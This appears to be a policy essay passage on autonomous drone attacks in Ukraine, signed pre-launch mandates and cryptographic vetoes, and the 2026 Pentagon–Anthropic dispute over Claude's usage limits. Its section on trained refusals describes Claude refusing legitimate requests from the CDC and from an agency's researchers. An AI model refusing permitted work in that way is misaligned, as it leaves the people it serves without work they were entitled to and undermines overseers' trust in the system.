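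### Ten drones near Bakhmut

In June 2026 New Scientist published claims by Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, about a test two years earlier. According to Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026), he said that ten quadcopters flew towards the front line near Bakhmut with instructions to destroy everything they encountered, and that they killed two Russian soldiers. *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026), also in Small Wars Journal, adds that somebody switched the drones to a "Terminator mode", after which they cut their communications link and searched for targets with onboard AI.

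Nobody watched the attack, because the drones sent back no video. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used 10 AI controlled Terminator drones to kill Russian soldiers* reports that piloted drones inspected the area afterwards, and that the victims were judged to include "a couple of soldiers, one truck". On an active front, such an inspection cannot easily rule out that another weapon hit them. Kyiv has not confirmed the test. Kokhanovskyy wants Ukraine to relax its rules and is building a 64-drone interceptor battery, so he gains from the attention. But his story embarrasses a government that officially fields no such weapons, so he is less likely to have invented it. The claim is plausible, but no independent evidence supports it.

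Ukraine's rules prohibit fully autonomous targeting at the final stage. But Meduza reports that Mykhailo Fedorov, the former defence minister, said Ukrainian forces are testing systems in Crimea that select targets independently. It adds that nobody has reported deaths from those attacks. It is unclear whether the rules exempt tests. A signature check could prevent a unit from changing a drone's mode, which a written rule cannot do. The change is a single step before launch, while the drone is still within reach, so a lock could guard it much as a Permissive Action Link guards the arming of a bomb.

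### The gas station in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone crashed into a wall near a gas station in the city of Zaporizhzhia. The explosion killed a 19-year-old student, Tetiana Bubynets, and two men. Ukrainian commanders, drone experts and forensic investigators told the New York Times that the drone had no pilot. They said operators had programmed it to fly to that gas station, where its software would choose the exact target, most likely propane tanks.

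There is good evidence that nobody was steering. The investigators found cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator, and none of the roughly six drones in the group was transmitting. But a drone flying to stored coordinates would not transmit either, so the lack of transmissions does not show that software chose the target.

The evidence on targeting comes from a computer module inside the drone, an Nvidia Jetson Orin that costs a few hundred dollars. Ukrainian officials said the module was unencrypted, so they could read the terrain images it used for navigation and the code that showed which objects it had been trained to attack. Kateryna Bondar, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, called the module "the best proof" that Russia was experimenting with autonomous AI. The module alone is weaker evidence than the code because it could have been there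 only for navigation, but the public account of the code comes from the officials. The Times photographed modules in two other drones that had failed to explode, and Nvidia confirmed the model. Meduza points out that the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the Times article.

A cryptographic veto would probably not have saved the people killed. Local air defence officials say Russia has been aiming these drones at recruitment centres and at pumps and propane tanks at gas stations. If so, the attack was within the drone's orders, and a Russian official holding a key would presumably have authorised it. The drone also seems to have killed people because it missed its target. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, observes that its operators selected a category of target, not a specific victim. Anyone who signs a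 mandate for such a drone will also be approving only a category of target, even if their government means well.

### A mandate signed before launch

If nobody can approve an attack while the drone is in the air, the key holders have to approve it on the ground. They sign a mandate, technicians load it onto the drone over a cable or a short-range link, and the drone's checking module enforces it throughout the flight.

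The mandate has to last at least as long as the flight. A drone flying at 100 km/h needs 24 minutes to reach a target area 40 kilometres away, so with six minutes to search, its mandate must run for 30 minutes. If the mandate limited only the time, the drone could attack anywhere within 50 kilometres of its launch site, an area of about 7,850 square kilometres.

The mandate therefore also needs a boundary, and the checking module needs the drone's position. Jammers often disrupt satellite navigation too, which is one reason to give a drone terrain images. If the module relies on the drone's navigation software, a two-kilometre error there shifts the boundary by two kilometres. The designers could make the module lock the weapon whenever the drone's position is uncertain, but an enemy could then disarm the drones by disrupting their navigation.

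Withdrawing approval is harder. Suppose the minister signs at 12:00 and learns at 12:05 that the vehicles in the area are carrying refugees. The stop order can't get through, so the drone can still attack until 12:30 and fly another 42 kilometres in that time. For the same reason, a government preparing for a ceasefire that starts at noon must stop signing 30-minute mandates at 11:30, so that the last ones expire in time.

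A small receiver for stop orders might help. A common type of digital signature takes up 64 bytes, so a stop order could fit into about 100 bytes, which would take eight seconds to send at 100 bits a second. Live video needs perhaps ten thousand times that speed, and slow signals are much harder to jam. A drone that only received signals would not reveal its position by transmitting, but the minister would not know whether it had received the order. The army would also have to fit the receivers and leave them connected, and the drones in Zaporizhzhia had no antennas.

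A mandate also creates a record, which matters because attacks without a link leave little evidence. Small Wars Journal notes that investigators may have no operator logs or video feeds to examine. Castellanos-Jankiewicz argues that once a drone is jammed, only what people put into it before launch is relevant to deciding who is liable. An archive of signed mandates would preserve part of this, including who approved the flight, when, and for which area. To be useful in an inquiry, each mandate should also include the fingerprint of the drone's software, because an update after approval can change what the drone attacks.

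The mandate stored in the drone needs to be encrypted. Several of the Russian drones came down almost intact, and an enemy who recovered a drone with a readable mandate would learn the area and hours of the operation. The enemy could not use the mandate to attack anyone after it expired, at least while the checking module remained secure.

### Three thousand signatures an hour

Shorter mandates give a drone less time to act against the key holders' wishes, but they require more signatures. The table shows the work involved for 500 drones in the air around the clock, if an official spends 30 seconds on each mandate for each drone.

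| Mandate length | Distance covered at 100 km/h | Signatures an hour | Officials needed at any moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 17 km | 3,000 | 25 |
| 30 minutes | 50 km | 1,000 | 9 |
| 1 hour | 100 km | 500 | 5 |
| 2 hours | 200 km | 250 | 3 |

The 25 officials in the top row would have to work without a break. Three shifts would take 75 people, and also requiring two signatures would take 150. The ten-minute mandates need a working link for each renewal, so they work only where nobody is jamming, and there a civilian could also send an ordinary stop order.

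The usual solution is to approve drones in groups. If the same 500 drones fly in ten groups of 50, ten-minute mandates need only 60 signatures an hour. One official could spend a minute on each, twice as long as before, but that is 1.2 seconds per drone. A mistaken signature would also release 50 drones, and each mandate must cover a larger area. If each drone has two square kilometres to search, a mandate for one drone might cover a single farm, while a mandate for the group covers 100 square kilometres and perhaps several villages.

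An army could also let a computer renew the mandates automatically unless an official objects. That would almost eliminate the work, but it would turn a permission design into a stop design with a ten-minute delay. The mandates would keep renewing even if the official was asleep or had been locked up by a plotter.

### A mission plan enforced by a chip

*Law at the Speed of AI*, a November 2026 preprint by Blycha, Myint and colleagues, sets out the "Autonomy Under Law Architecture" (AULA), probably the most detailed published design for signed mandates that work without a link. The paper is mainly about commercial AI agents, software that acts for companies and needs a clear legal owner, but a short part applies the idea to defence.

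It would work like this:

1. The defence organisation registers the drone, which ties it to a legally responsible body.
2. A planner writes the mission plan in the usual military format and adds machine-readable clauses. Each clause pairs a paragraph of the order with a fixed rule, such as a permitted area, period or class of target.
3. An officer approves the plan with a cryptographic signature, and the system records who approved it.
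4. Before launch, the clauses that must work offline go to a dedicated chip in the drone.
5. The chip tests each manoeuvre against the clauses and refuses any outside them, with or without a link.
6. When the link returns, the drone sends back a record of the chip's decisions and receives any withdrawal of its authority, which stops it.

If the link never returns, the authority ends at the limits set in the plan. Blycha and colleagues compare the officer to an investor who sets in advance the prices at which to buy and sell shares. The trades happen without the investor but still count as the investor's decisions.

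Part of the design resembles a cryptographic veto. A clause can require several people, such as a commander and a legal officer, to separately approve a certain class of engagement. Each approval supplies a piece of the credential that unlocks it, as in a threshold scheme. The mathematics would also work with a judge or a member of parliament, but the proposal is for control within the military. On a jammed drone, every approval would have to arrive before the link failed, so the approvals would cover a type of attack rather than a particular one.

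Another limit of the fixed rules is that the chip has to rely on the drone's AI to label the class of a target. Blycha and colleagues accept that a clause can omit something that turns out to matter, and they leave the commander and the legal officer to make the legal judgements about distinguishing soldiers from civilians and about proportionate harm.

Nobody has tested the design on an armed drone. The worked example is a fictional search and rescue drone in the mountains of "State A", and the paper leaves autonomous weapons to a later paper. The researchers are running simulations on a supercomputer to compare the harm AI agents do with and without AULA, but have not yet published numerical results. They call their claims that the architecture prevents certain failures "design claims", which still need a formal specification and a model of possible attacks. That work has to cover how a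 check behaves after losing contact with headquarters, as it might on a drone cut off from its operator.

The rescue drone also returns from its mission, whereas an attack drone is usually destroyed, and the chip's record of its decisions would be destroyed with it. Investigators would have the signed plan but no record of how the drone had followed it. An army could limit the loss by having the drone transmit a short record just before impact, if the link worked.

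### Whether approvers really decide

Even a well-designed mandate depends on somebody reading it. Blycha and colleagues admit that their system records approvals given without evaluation but does not prevent them. The person who signed remains responsible, as with a contract, but that will not necessarily make a tired official read the next mandate.

Witnesses raised the same concern about targeting at a hearing of the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a body of the US House of Representatives, on 16 September 2026. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports the testimony of Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance. She said that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control", and that the person pressing it often lacks the time, the information or the ability to challenge the system's recommendation.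 In Ukraine, she said, AI had cut decision times from hours to minutes. Steckler describes a similar change in American air strikes on Iran, where narrow AI tools that help people process data significantly increased the strikes' speed and scale.

Mysyshyn's expert testimony describes how approval could become a formality, but it is not an experiment and does not measure how often this happens. Faster approvals are also not necessarily worse, since good software might bring an official the relevant facts sooner.

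The job would probably be hard to do well. Suppose one mandate in 1,000 is seriously wrong. An official who reads 120 an hour would see a bad one about once every eight hours, after approving hundreds that were fine. The 25 officials would face three bad mandates an hour between them, and if they caught half, 36 a day would still get through. The Therac-25 operators were under much less pressure, and they still fell into the habit of continuing past error messages.

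Drill orders like those an auditor might send to key holders could measure how often officials miss bad mandates, with a safeguard to keep the drills from reaching any drone. If one mandate in 50 were a drill, an official would see 20 drills in a little over eight hours. Someone who refused all 20 would very probably have a true detection rate above 86 percent. Someone who missed five would need more time for each mandate or a transfer to other work. The drills would also keep officials alert, because bad mandates would no longer be rare.

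But even a careful official who is offered three strikes cannot tell whether the software discarded a fourth option, such as waiting an hour. The Breaking Defense opinion article that warned of late approval proposes building the commander's intent into the software from the start, as constraints and weights that shape everything the system does, more or less strongly depending on the circumstances.

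This would give people influence earlier, while they still have options, but it suits a civilian veto poorly because the weights are matters of degree. A checking module can establish whether a drone is inside Area K, and a judge can understand what that means, but few judges could tell from a table of weights how readily the system would attack near a village. The article offers no test results, and its scheme would give much of the real authority to the people who set the weights. Civilians who want a say would do better to sign hard limits and require that the weights cannot override them.

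### Decisions that a civilian veto could cover

The decision to start a campaign is the easiest for civilians to control because it is rare, usually allows days for debate, and doesn't require drones to be in contact while parliament votes. Parliament could sign a certificate that lets the defence minister's key approve drone attacks in a particular war for, say, 90 days. The drones would accept the minister's mandates only with a valid certificate, which technicians could load at the depot. AULA has a similar chain, in which each level can pass on only part of the authority it received. Parliament could end the campaign by refusing to renew the certificate, as with expiring updates for sealed chips.

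Drones are still within reach before takeoff, so a minister and a judge could sign a release for each wave then, including whether the drones may choose their own targets. With 20 waves a day and ten minutes for each, an approver would work 200 minutes a day. An army that launched single drones whenever a target appeared would need a different arrangement, such as a daily release for each unit with a limit on the number of drones.

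Civilians can also decide which areas the force may enter, as long as they draw the boundaries beforehand. Where drones first cross friendly territory, the army could add a last checkpoint before the jamming begins. If the checkpoint were a line ten kilometres short of the front, a drone flying at 100 km/h would cross it six minutes before reaching the front. A drone that had received a stop order, or had no current mandate, would turn back at the line. The enemy could extend its jamming to cover the line, so the army would need to be able to move the line with the key holders' approval.

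Control should be tightest for domestic use, where the danger of a coup is greatest and an invading army is usually not jamming the signal. Drones over a capital in peacetime could need a new signature every ten minutes and stop if it didn't arrive, so a plotter who jammed the approvers' signal would stop his own force. Five groups of drones would need only 30 signatures an hour.

A rule that drones need parliament's approval to attack anywhere inside the country would have covered almost all of Ukraine's defence against Russia, including the fighting at Bakhmut and Zaporizhzhia. A workable rule would instead name specific places, like the narrower rule for Seoul, and could add cities far from the front and any action against a crowd. Even then, somebody would have to change the list when the front moved, and a president might claim that it had moved to the capital.

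Officials cannot feasibly approve individual shots, because the drone may have no link over the front line, and even with a good link there is not enough time. At 100 km/h, a drone that recognises a target 500 metres away reaches it in 18 seconds, while the officials in the table need 30 seconds for each signature. The drone could circle while it waited, but that would give the people below more time to escape or shoot it down, and no army is likely to accept that thousands of times a day.

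## Washington's 2026 dispute over who may block military AI

In the United States, limits on military AI come mainly from supply contracts and a Pentagon directive, neither of which can technically prevent a system from operating. A dispute over one such contract became public early in 2026. In February, Defense Secretary Hegseth accused the supplier, Anthropic, of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations, although the company had no means of switching off its Claude models.

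### Two uses that Anthropic refused

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Since March 2025 the Defense Department has had Claude Gov, a set of versions made for national security work, through Anthropic's partner companies. The terms of use always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, and at first the department didn't treat these limits as a danger. It gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after vetting it for 18 months, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. The fullest account is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin relied mostly on facts that neither side disputed.

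That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on a new military platform. The department told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept the two on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. For three months its chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged draft wording with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the harm a mistake could do. He also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

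In January 2026 Hegseth ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services. He met Amodei on 24 February, called Anthropic's concerns understandable, and said other suppliers had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or the department might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Lin pointed out that these threats contradict each other, because the second treats the company as essential to national security.

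Amodei refused publicly on 26 February but accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, giving agencies such as the Pentagon up to six months to phase them out. A little over an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and said nobody who did business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. On 2 March Michael wrote the memo justifying the designation. Two days later he emailed Amodei about the contract they were still negotiating and said "I think we are very close here."

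Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that the department had no interest in either of the uses Anthropic had ruled out: mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, and autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, according to the radio station WFMD. The dispute was therefore mainly about who could rule out those uses.

### A contract, a switch and a trained refusal

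If a customer breaks a contractual limit on how software may be used, the supplier can sue or stop doing business, but the software keeps working. A technical block stops the software regardless of the contract. On classified networks, Anthropic had only the contract. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described the usage policy as "a purely contractual limit" that the company could not enforce technologically. Once Anthropic hands over the model, the government or its contractors run it, and the company cannot see what users ask or "access, alter, or shut down" the model. Claude Gov includes software that scores requests for risk, but Anthropic does not receive the scores and the software cannot intervene.

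Elon Musk was in a stronger position over Crimea than Anthropic was in this dispute, because his company runs the Starlink service that Ukrainian forces wanted to use. Anthropic could have withheld its next model, but the army would still have had the current one.

Michael claimed the opposite in his memo, that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of a war. The government later abandoned the claim that the company could manipulate Claude Gov after deployment, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). It could still cite Claude's training, because developers train models to decline some requests, and a model retains that training without any connection to its developer. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic worked with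 the government to fix the problem.

A trained refusal can block an action, but it is a poor veto because nobody decides at the time whether to use it, and no official can lift it by signing an approval. It may also appear where nobody intended, as the disease centre found. The army can look for such refusals before it fields a model, and the department and its cloud providers do test each new version of Claude.

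Michael told the court that, at a December 2025 meeting, Anthropic's leaders said the department would have to call Anthropic in real time for an exception to one of the company's two prohibitions. This would make a private company the only approver, though no technical mechanism would enforce its decisions. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage policy. Both accounts could be accurate, since a company that offers exceptions on request becomes an approver even if it did not seek that role.

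### Two courts and two laws

The department had designated Anthropic under two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. The law in the California case covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March and ruled against most of them on 27 August. She found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, had given it no proper chance to respond beforehand, and had no basis for calling it a saboteur. She also said the department was free to choose a different supplier.

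Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the second law covers the risk that "any person" may do such things. The federal appeals court in Washington refused in April to suspend that designation, and on 25 September it upheld it by two votes to one. The majority decided that the law does not require bad intent, though the dissenting judge thought it required malice. The majority also accepted that Claude's training alone could constrain military operations, even if Anthropic had no access afterwards. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the judges relied on evidence that Claude had refused researchers' questions at one agency and that Anthropic had asserted that a potential operation would break its terms.

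The evidence about the operation is contested. According to the California record, an Anthropic executive questioned Claude's use in an operation while talking to a software supplier. If this is the same episode, it is weak evidence of a veto, because no one in the California case disputed that Amodei had told the department before the designation that he did not object to that use.

The two courts also disagree about the government's motive. Lin concluded that it was reacting to what Anthropic said in public, while the appeals court's majority concluded that it was reacting to Anthropic refusing a contract clause. The timing fits Lin's view better, since Hegseth announced the punishment a day after Amodei's public statement and before the formal process had produced any findings. But Hegseth had threatened the designation if the company refused the clause, and the deadline was the day of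 his announcement.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely, because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

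Meanwhile the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its contracts. It had set 30 September as its deadline for ending all work with Anthropic, though Mondaq notes that contractors have to remove the products only when a contracting officer tells them to in writing. But in April, according to news reports cited in the California ruling, NASA and the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, began deploying Mythos, a newer Anthropic model.

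National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* suggests that, after the appeals court's ruling, the government may be able to use FASCSA against American suppliers whose restrictions conflict with its operational needs. A manufacturer that built a court's key into its drones without being asked would restrict the army far more than Anthropic did. If the ruling stands, the Pentagon could probably exclude that manufacturer, so companies would likely need the government's consent before building in a civilian key.

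### Should a supplier have a veto?

The best argument for the Pentagon is about reliability in the field. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. He objects to a supplier of essential technology keeping control over lawful military uses, because commanders then cannot be sure what will work. The problem would grow with ten suppliers, since a planner would have to check each one's prohibitions. There is also a democratic argument, since voters can remove a president and Congress can question a defense secretary, while Amodei is unelected.

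Anthropic could answer that it was describing its product. Amodei told Michael in January that the proposed limits came from knowing how the models behave and where they fail. An engine maker can likewise refuse to approve its engine above a certain speed without commanding the air force. This argument works well for the limits on weapons, because a company can know that its model makes too many mistakes. It works less well for surveillance, where Amodei objected partly because the law had not kept up with the technology, which is a political judgement. A company has the right to refuse to take part in something it thinks wrong, but that doesn't give it authority to settle the question for the country.

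The phrase "all lawful uses" also favors the Pentagon, because the main American rule on autonomous weapons is a directive that the Pentagon wrote and can rewrite. A supplier that accepts every lawful use of its model in weapons therefore largely accepts whatever the Pentagon decides to allow. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* describes a court filing in which seventeen former national security officials argue that developers will stop adding safeguards if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes can lead to a designation.

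Neither argument shows that a supplier is a good holder of a military veto. Anthropic's refusal protects the public only if every other capable supplier also refuses, and Hegseth said that others never had. On the day he cut ties with Anthropic, OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon. The deal reportedly included a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in an internal memo, although he was not a neutral judge of a rival. Unlike a court, a company also depends on its customers. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, and a smaller company might have given in.

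### Models the state can replace

Governments have a legitimate interest in not depending on one company's permission. In *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, a preprint prompted by the dispute, Wei and Shu (2026) call this interest "decision sovereignty". They define it as state control over which AI outputs may inform which actions, which model gets which task, when a model changes, when the system refuses or refers a decision to a superior, what records it keeps, and who gives final approval. A supplier can weaken this control without commanding anyone, by building refusals into a model, altering it in an update or threatening to withdraw it. Soldiers might also get used to working within the model's limits.

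Wei and Shu would confine commercial models to analysis. State-owned software would choose among the models, apply the rules and keep the logs. A separate authorisation layer would hold back any consequential action until a designated person or institution approved it. For every system, Wei and Shu suggest asking whether the mission could continue if one supplier changed its policy or withdrew. The Pentagon did not do well on this test in February 2026, since it allowed up to six months to replace Claude.

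The preprint makes an argument and reports no experiments. Wei and Shu keep the inner workings of their design secret, so outsiders cannot check whether it would work. The preprint is useful as a description of what a state would want.

A civilian veto would fit well in the authorisation layer. If the check is outside the commercial model, the army can replace Claude with a rival's model and still need a judge's signature. The supplier would no longer have to decide which operations are acceptable, which would remove the Pentagon's strongest complaint. But Wei and Shu treat the state as one person. A president who controlled all six elements would have complete decision sovereignty, including the power to change what the system refuses. Their "institutional approval" could mean approval by a court or a legislature, or equally by the president's own staff.

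### Directive 3000.09 and the June memorandum

Directive 3000.09, the Defense Department's policy on autonomy in weapons, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not ban autonomous weapons. The current text dates from January 2023, unless the department has replaced it since the summer.

Weapons that would choose and attack targets by themselves generally need approval from three senior officials before development, and again before the armed forces field them. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff are approvers both times, joined by the under secretary for research at the first stage and the under secretary for acquisition at the second. The deputy secretary can waive this review for an urgent military need, though the weapon still needs a legal review.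 The defence act for fiscal year 2024 requires the secretary to report changes to the policy to the defence committees in Congress within 30 days of making them.

Two of the three approvers at each stage are civilians, but the president can dismiss all of them. They also approve types of weapon rather than individual operations, so once a drone has passed both reviews, a general could send it to surround a parliament without going back to them. Under one rule in the directive, which resembles a mandate, a weapon should finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended, and otherwise stop or ask an operator. But the commander sets those limits, and nobody has to sign them.

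In his national security memorandum of 5 June 2026, Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and told it to remove unnecessary barriers to deploying AI quickly. The deadline passed on 3 September, and it is unclear whether the department met it. Hegseth has also told officials to find regulations that the department could revise without Congress and that slow the adoption of new technology, according to ExecutiveGov's *Pentagon Eyes $50B to Scale Autonomous Weapons Production*.

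### Kelly's amendment and the defence bill

Senator Mark Kelly, a Democrat and former navy pilot, wants to put the directive into law. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee adopted his amendment to the defence authorisation bill for fiscal year 2027 in June and sent the bill to the full Senate by 18 votes to 9. According to the article, the amendment would prevent the Pentagon from taking people out of decisions to kill, which would in effect override the part of Trump's memorandum that orders a new directive. Kelly voted against the whole bill, partly because of its cost and partly because Trump had gone to war with Iran in defiance of Congress.

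Under the amendment, a defense secretary could no longer rewrite the policy alone, and a president who wanted it gone would have to persuade Congress. The amendment would change much less about who approves an attack. Since it codifies the directive, approval would presumably stay with officials and commanders in the Pentagon. It would make a person responsible, but that person could be the one giving the unlawful order, as President Yoon was when he tried to empty the National Assembly.

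Human responsibility also doesn't guarantee a good decision. In the war with Iran, a missile struck a school near a military base and killed 175 people, most of them young girls. People speculated that Claude was involved. The technology scholar Kevin Baker instead blamed the people behind the targeting software, the Maven Smart System, because the system relied on old information. The school had been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound until 2016 at the latest. If Baker is right, a minister or judge shown the same outdated record might well have signed the order too.

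Senators Elissa Slotkin and Kirsten Gillibrand have introduced separate bills, the AI Guardrails Act and the Secure and Accountable Military AI Act. Kelly's provision has the advantage of being in the annual defence bill, which Congress reliably passes, but it still has to survive talks between the House and Senate. Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform* reports that the two chambers were negotiating a joint text in the autumn. In early December they had not yet voted on one. In October the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* called for the final version to include robust limits on military AI.

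### Paying for the automated force

While Congress debates these rules, the Pentagon is asking for money to field many more of the systems they would cover. The requested budget would raise funding for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, the office at the centre of the drone programme, from about $225 million to about $55 billion. Published accounts label the money differently; ExecutiveGov, for example, lists $53.6 billion under the Drone Dominance Program, including $16.9 billion to buy unmanned systems and $4.5 billion for "collaborative autonomy". Hegseth says the money would take the armed forces from thousands of autonomous systems to hundreds of thousands, and eventually millions.

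How Congress funds the drones could affect how much control it keeps. The administration wants the money through budget reconciliation, which lets the Senate pass spending by a simple majority. Senate rules keep most provisions that are not about money out of such bills, so a requirement for signature checks would probably have to go in another bill. If the request is a one-time investment, as Hegseth describes it, Congress would also have less money to withhold the following year.

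Senate appropriators have instead proposed a bill that would put an additional $3 billion for the drone group into the ordinary annual budget, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. Annual funding gives Congress a chance each year to demand a checking module or ask whether last year's modules still work. This leverage has limits, because Michael says that if Congress rejects the reconciliation money, the Pentagon would consider giving up some expensive conventional weapons to pay for drones.

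The cost of the check would probably not be the deciding factor. The Pentagon has a programme to buy about 340,000 small drones for $1 billion, or roughly $2,900 each. A $100 module would add a little over 3 percent to that price, although one sealed well enough to resist the army's own technicians would cost more.

### Who would have to agree

No rule now in force requires a drone to check anything before it obeys an order. The directive comes closest, with its limits on time and area, and Kelly's amendment would make the directive's requirement of human judgement harder to remove. Neither would give a key to anyone outside the Pentagon. Turning them into a cryptographic veto would require specifying which operations need a signature, naming a key holder the president cannot quickly replace, and letting that person's inspectors test the machines.

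Hegseth could order signature checks for drones without a new law, though a later secretary could cancel the order. He might accept the checks as protection against forged orders but, as Torges would expect, refuse to give a key to anyone who could use it to block him. Throughout 2026 he has objected to a veto that consisted of two contract clauses.

A law would last longer, but the president would have to sign it, or two thirds of each house would have to override his veto. The Democrats won both houses in the November midterm elections, according to Defense Daily's *Industry Groups ‘Urge’ Congress To Block Stock Buyback Restriction*, and the new Congress meets in January 2027. A simple majority lets them write the conditions into a bill but not override a veto. Their best leverage would again be funding. Senator Tim Kaine expected Congress to settle this year's defence policy and spending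 bills at the same time, according to Defense Daily's *Kaine*. If next year's bills also move together, Congress could bargain over both at once.

Congress would also have to choose the key holder carefully, because a member of Congress holding the key would face the constitutional limits that apply to nuclear launch orders. Drone makers would probably be the easiest to persuade, because a legally required signature check would be one more contract specification, and no supplier would have to defend it as its own idea.
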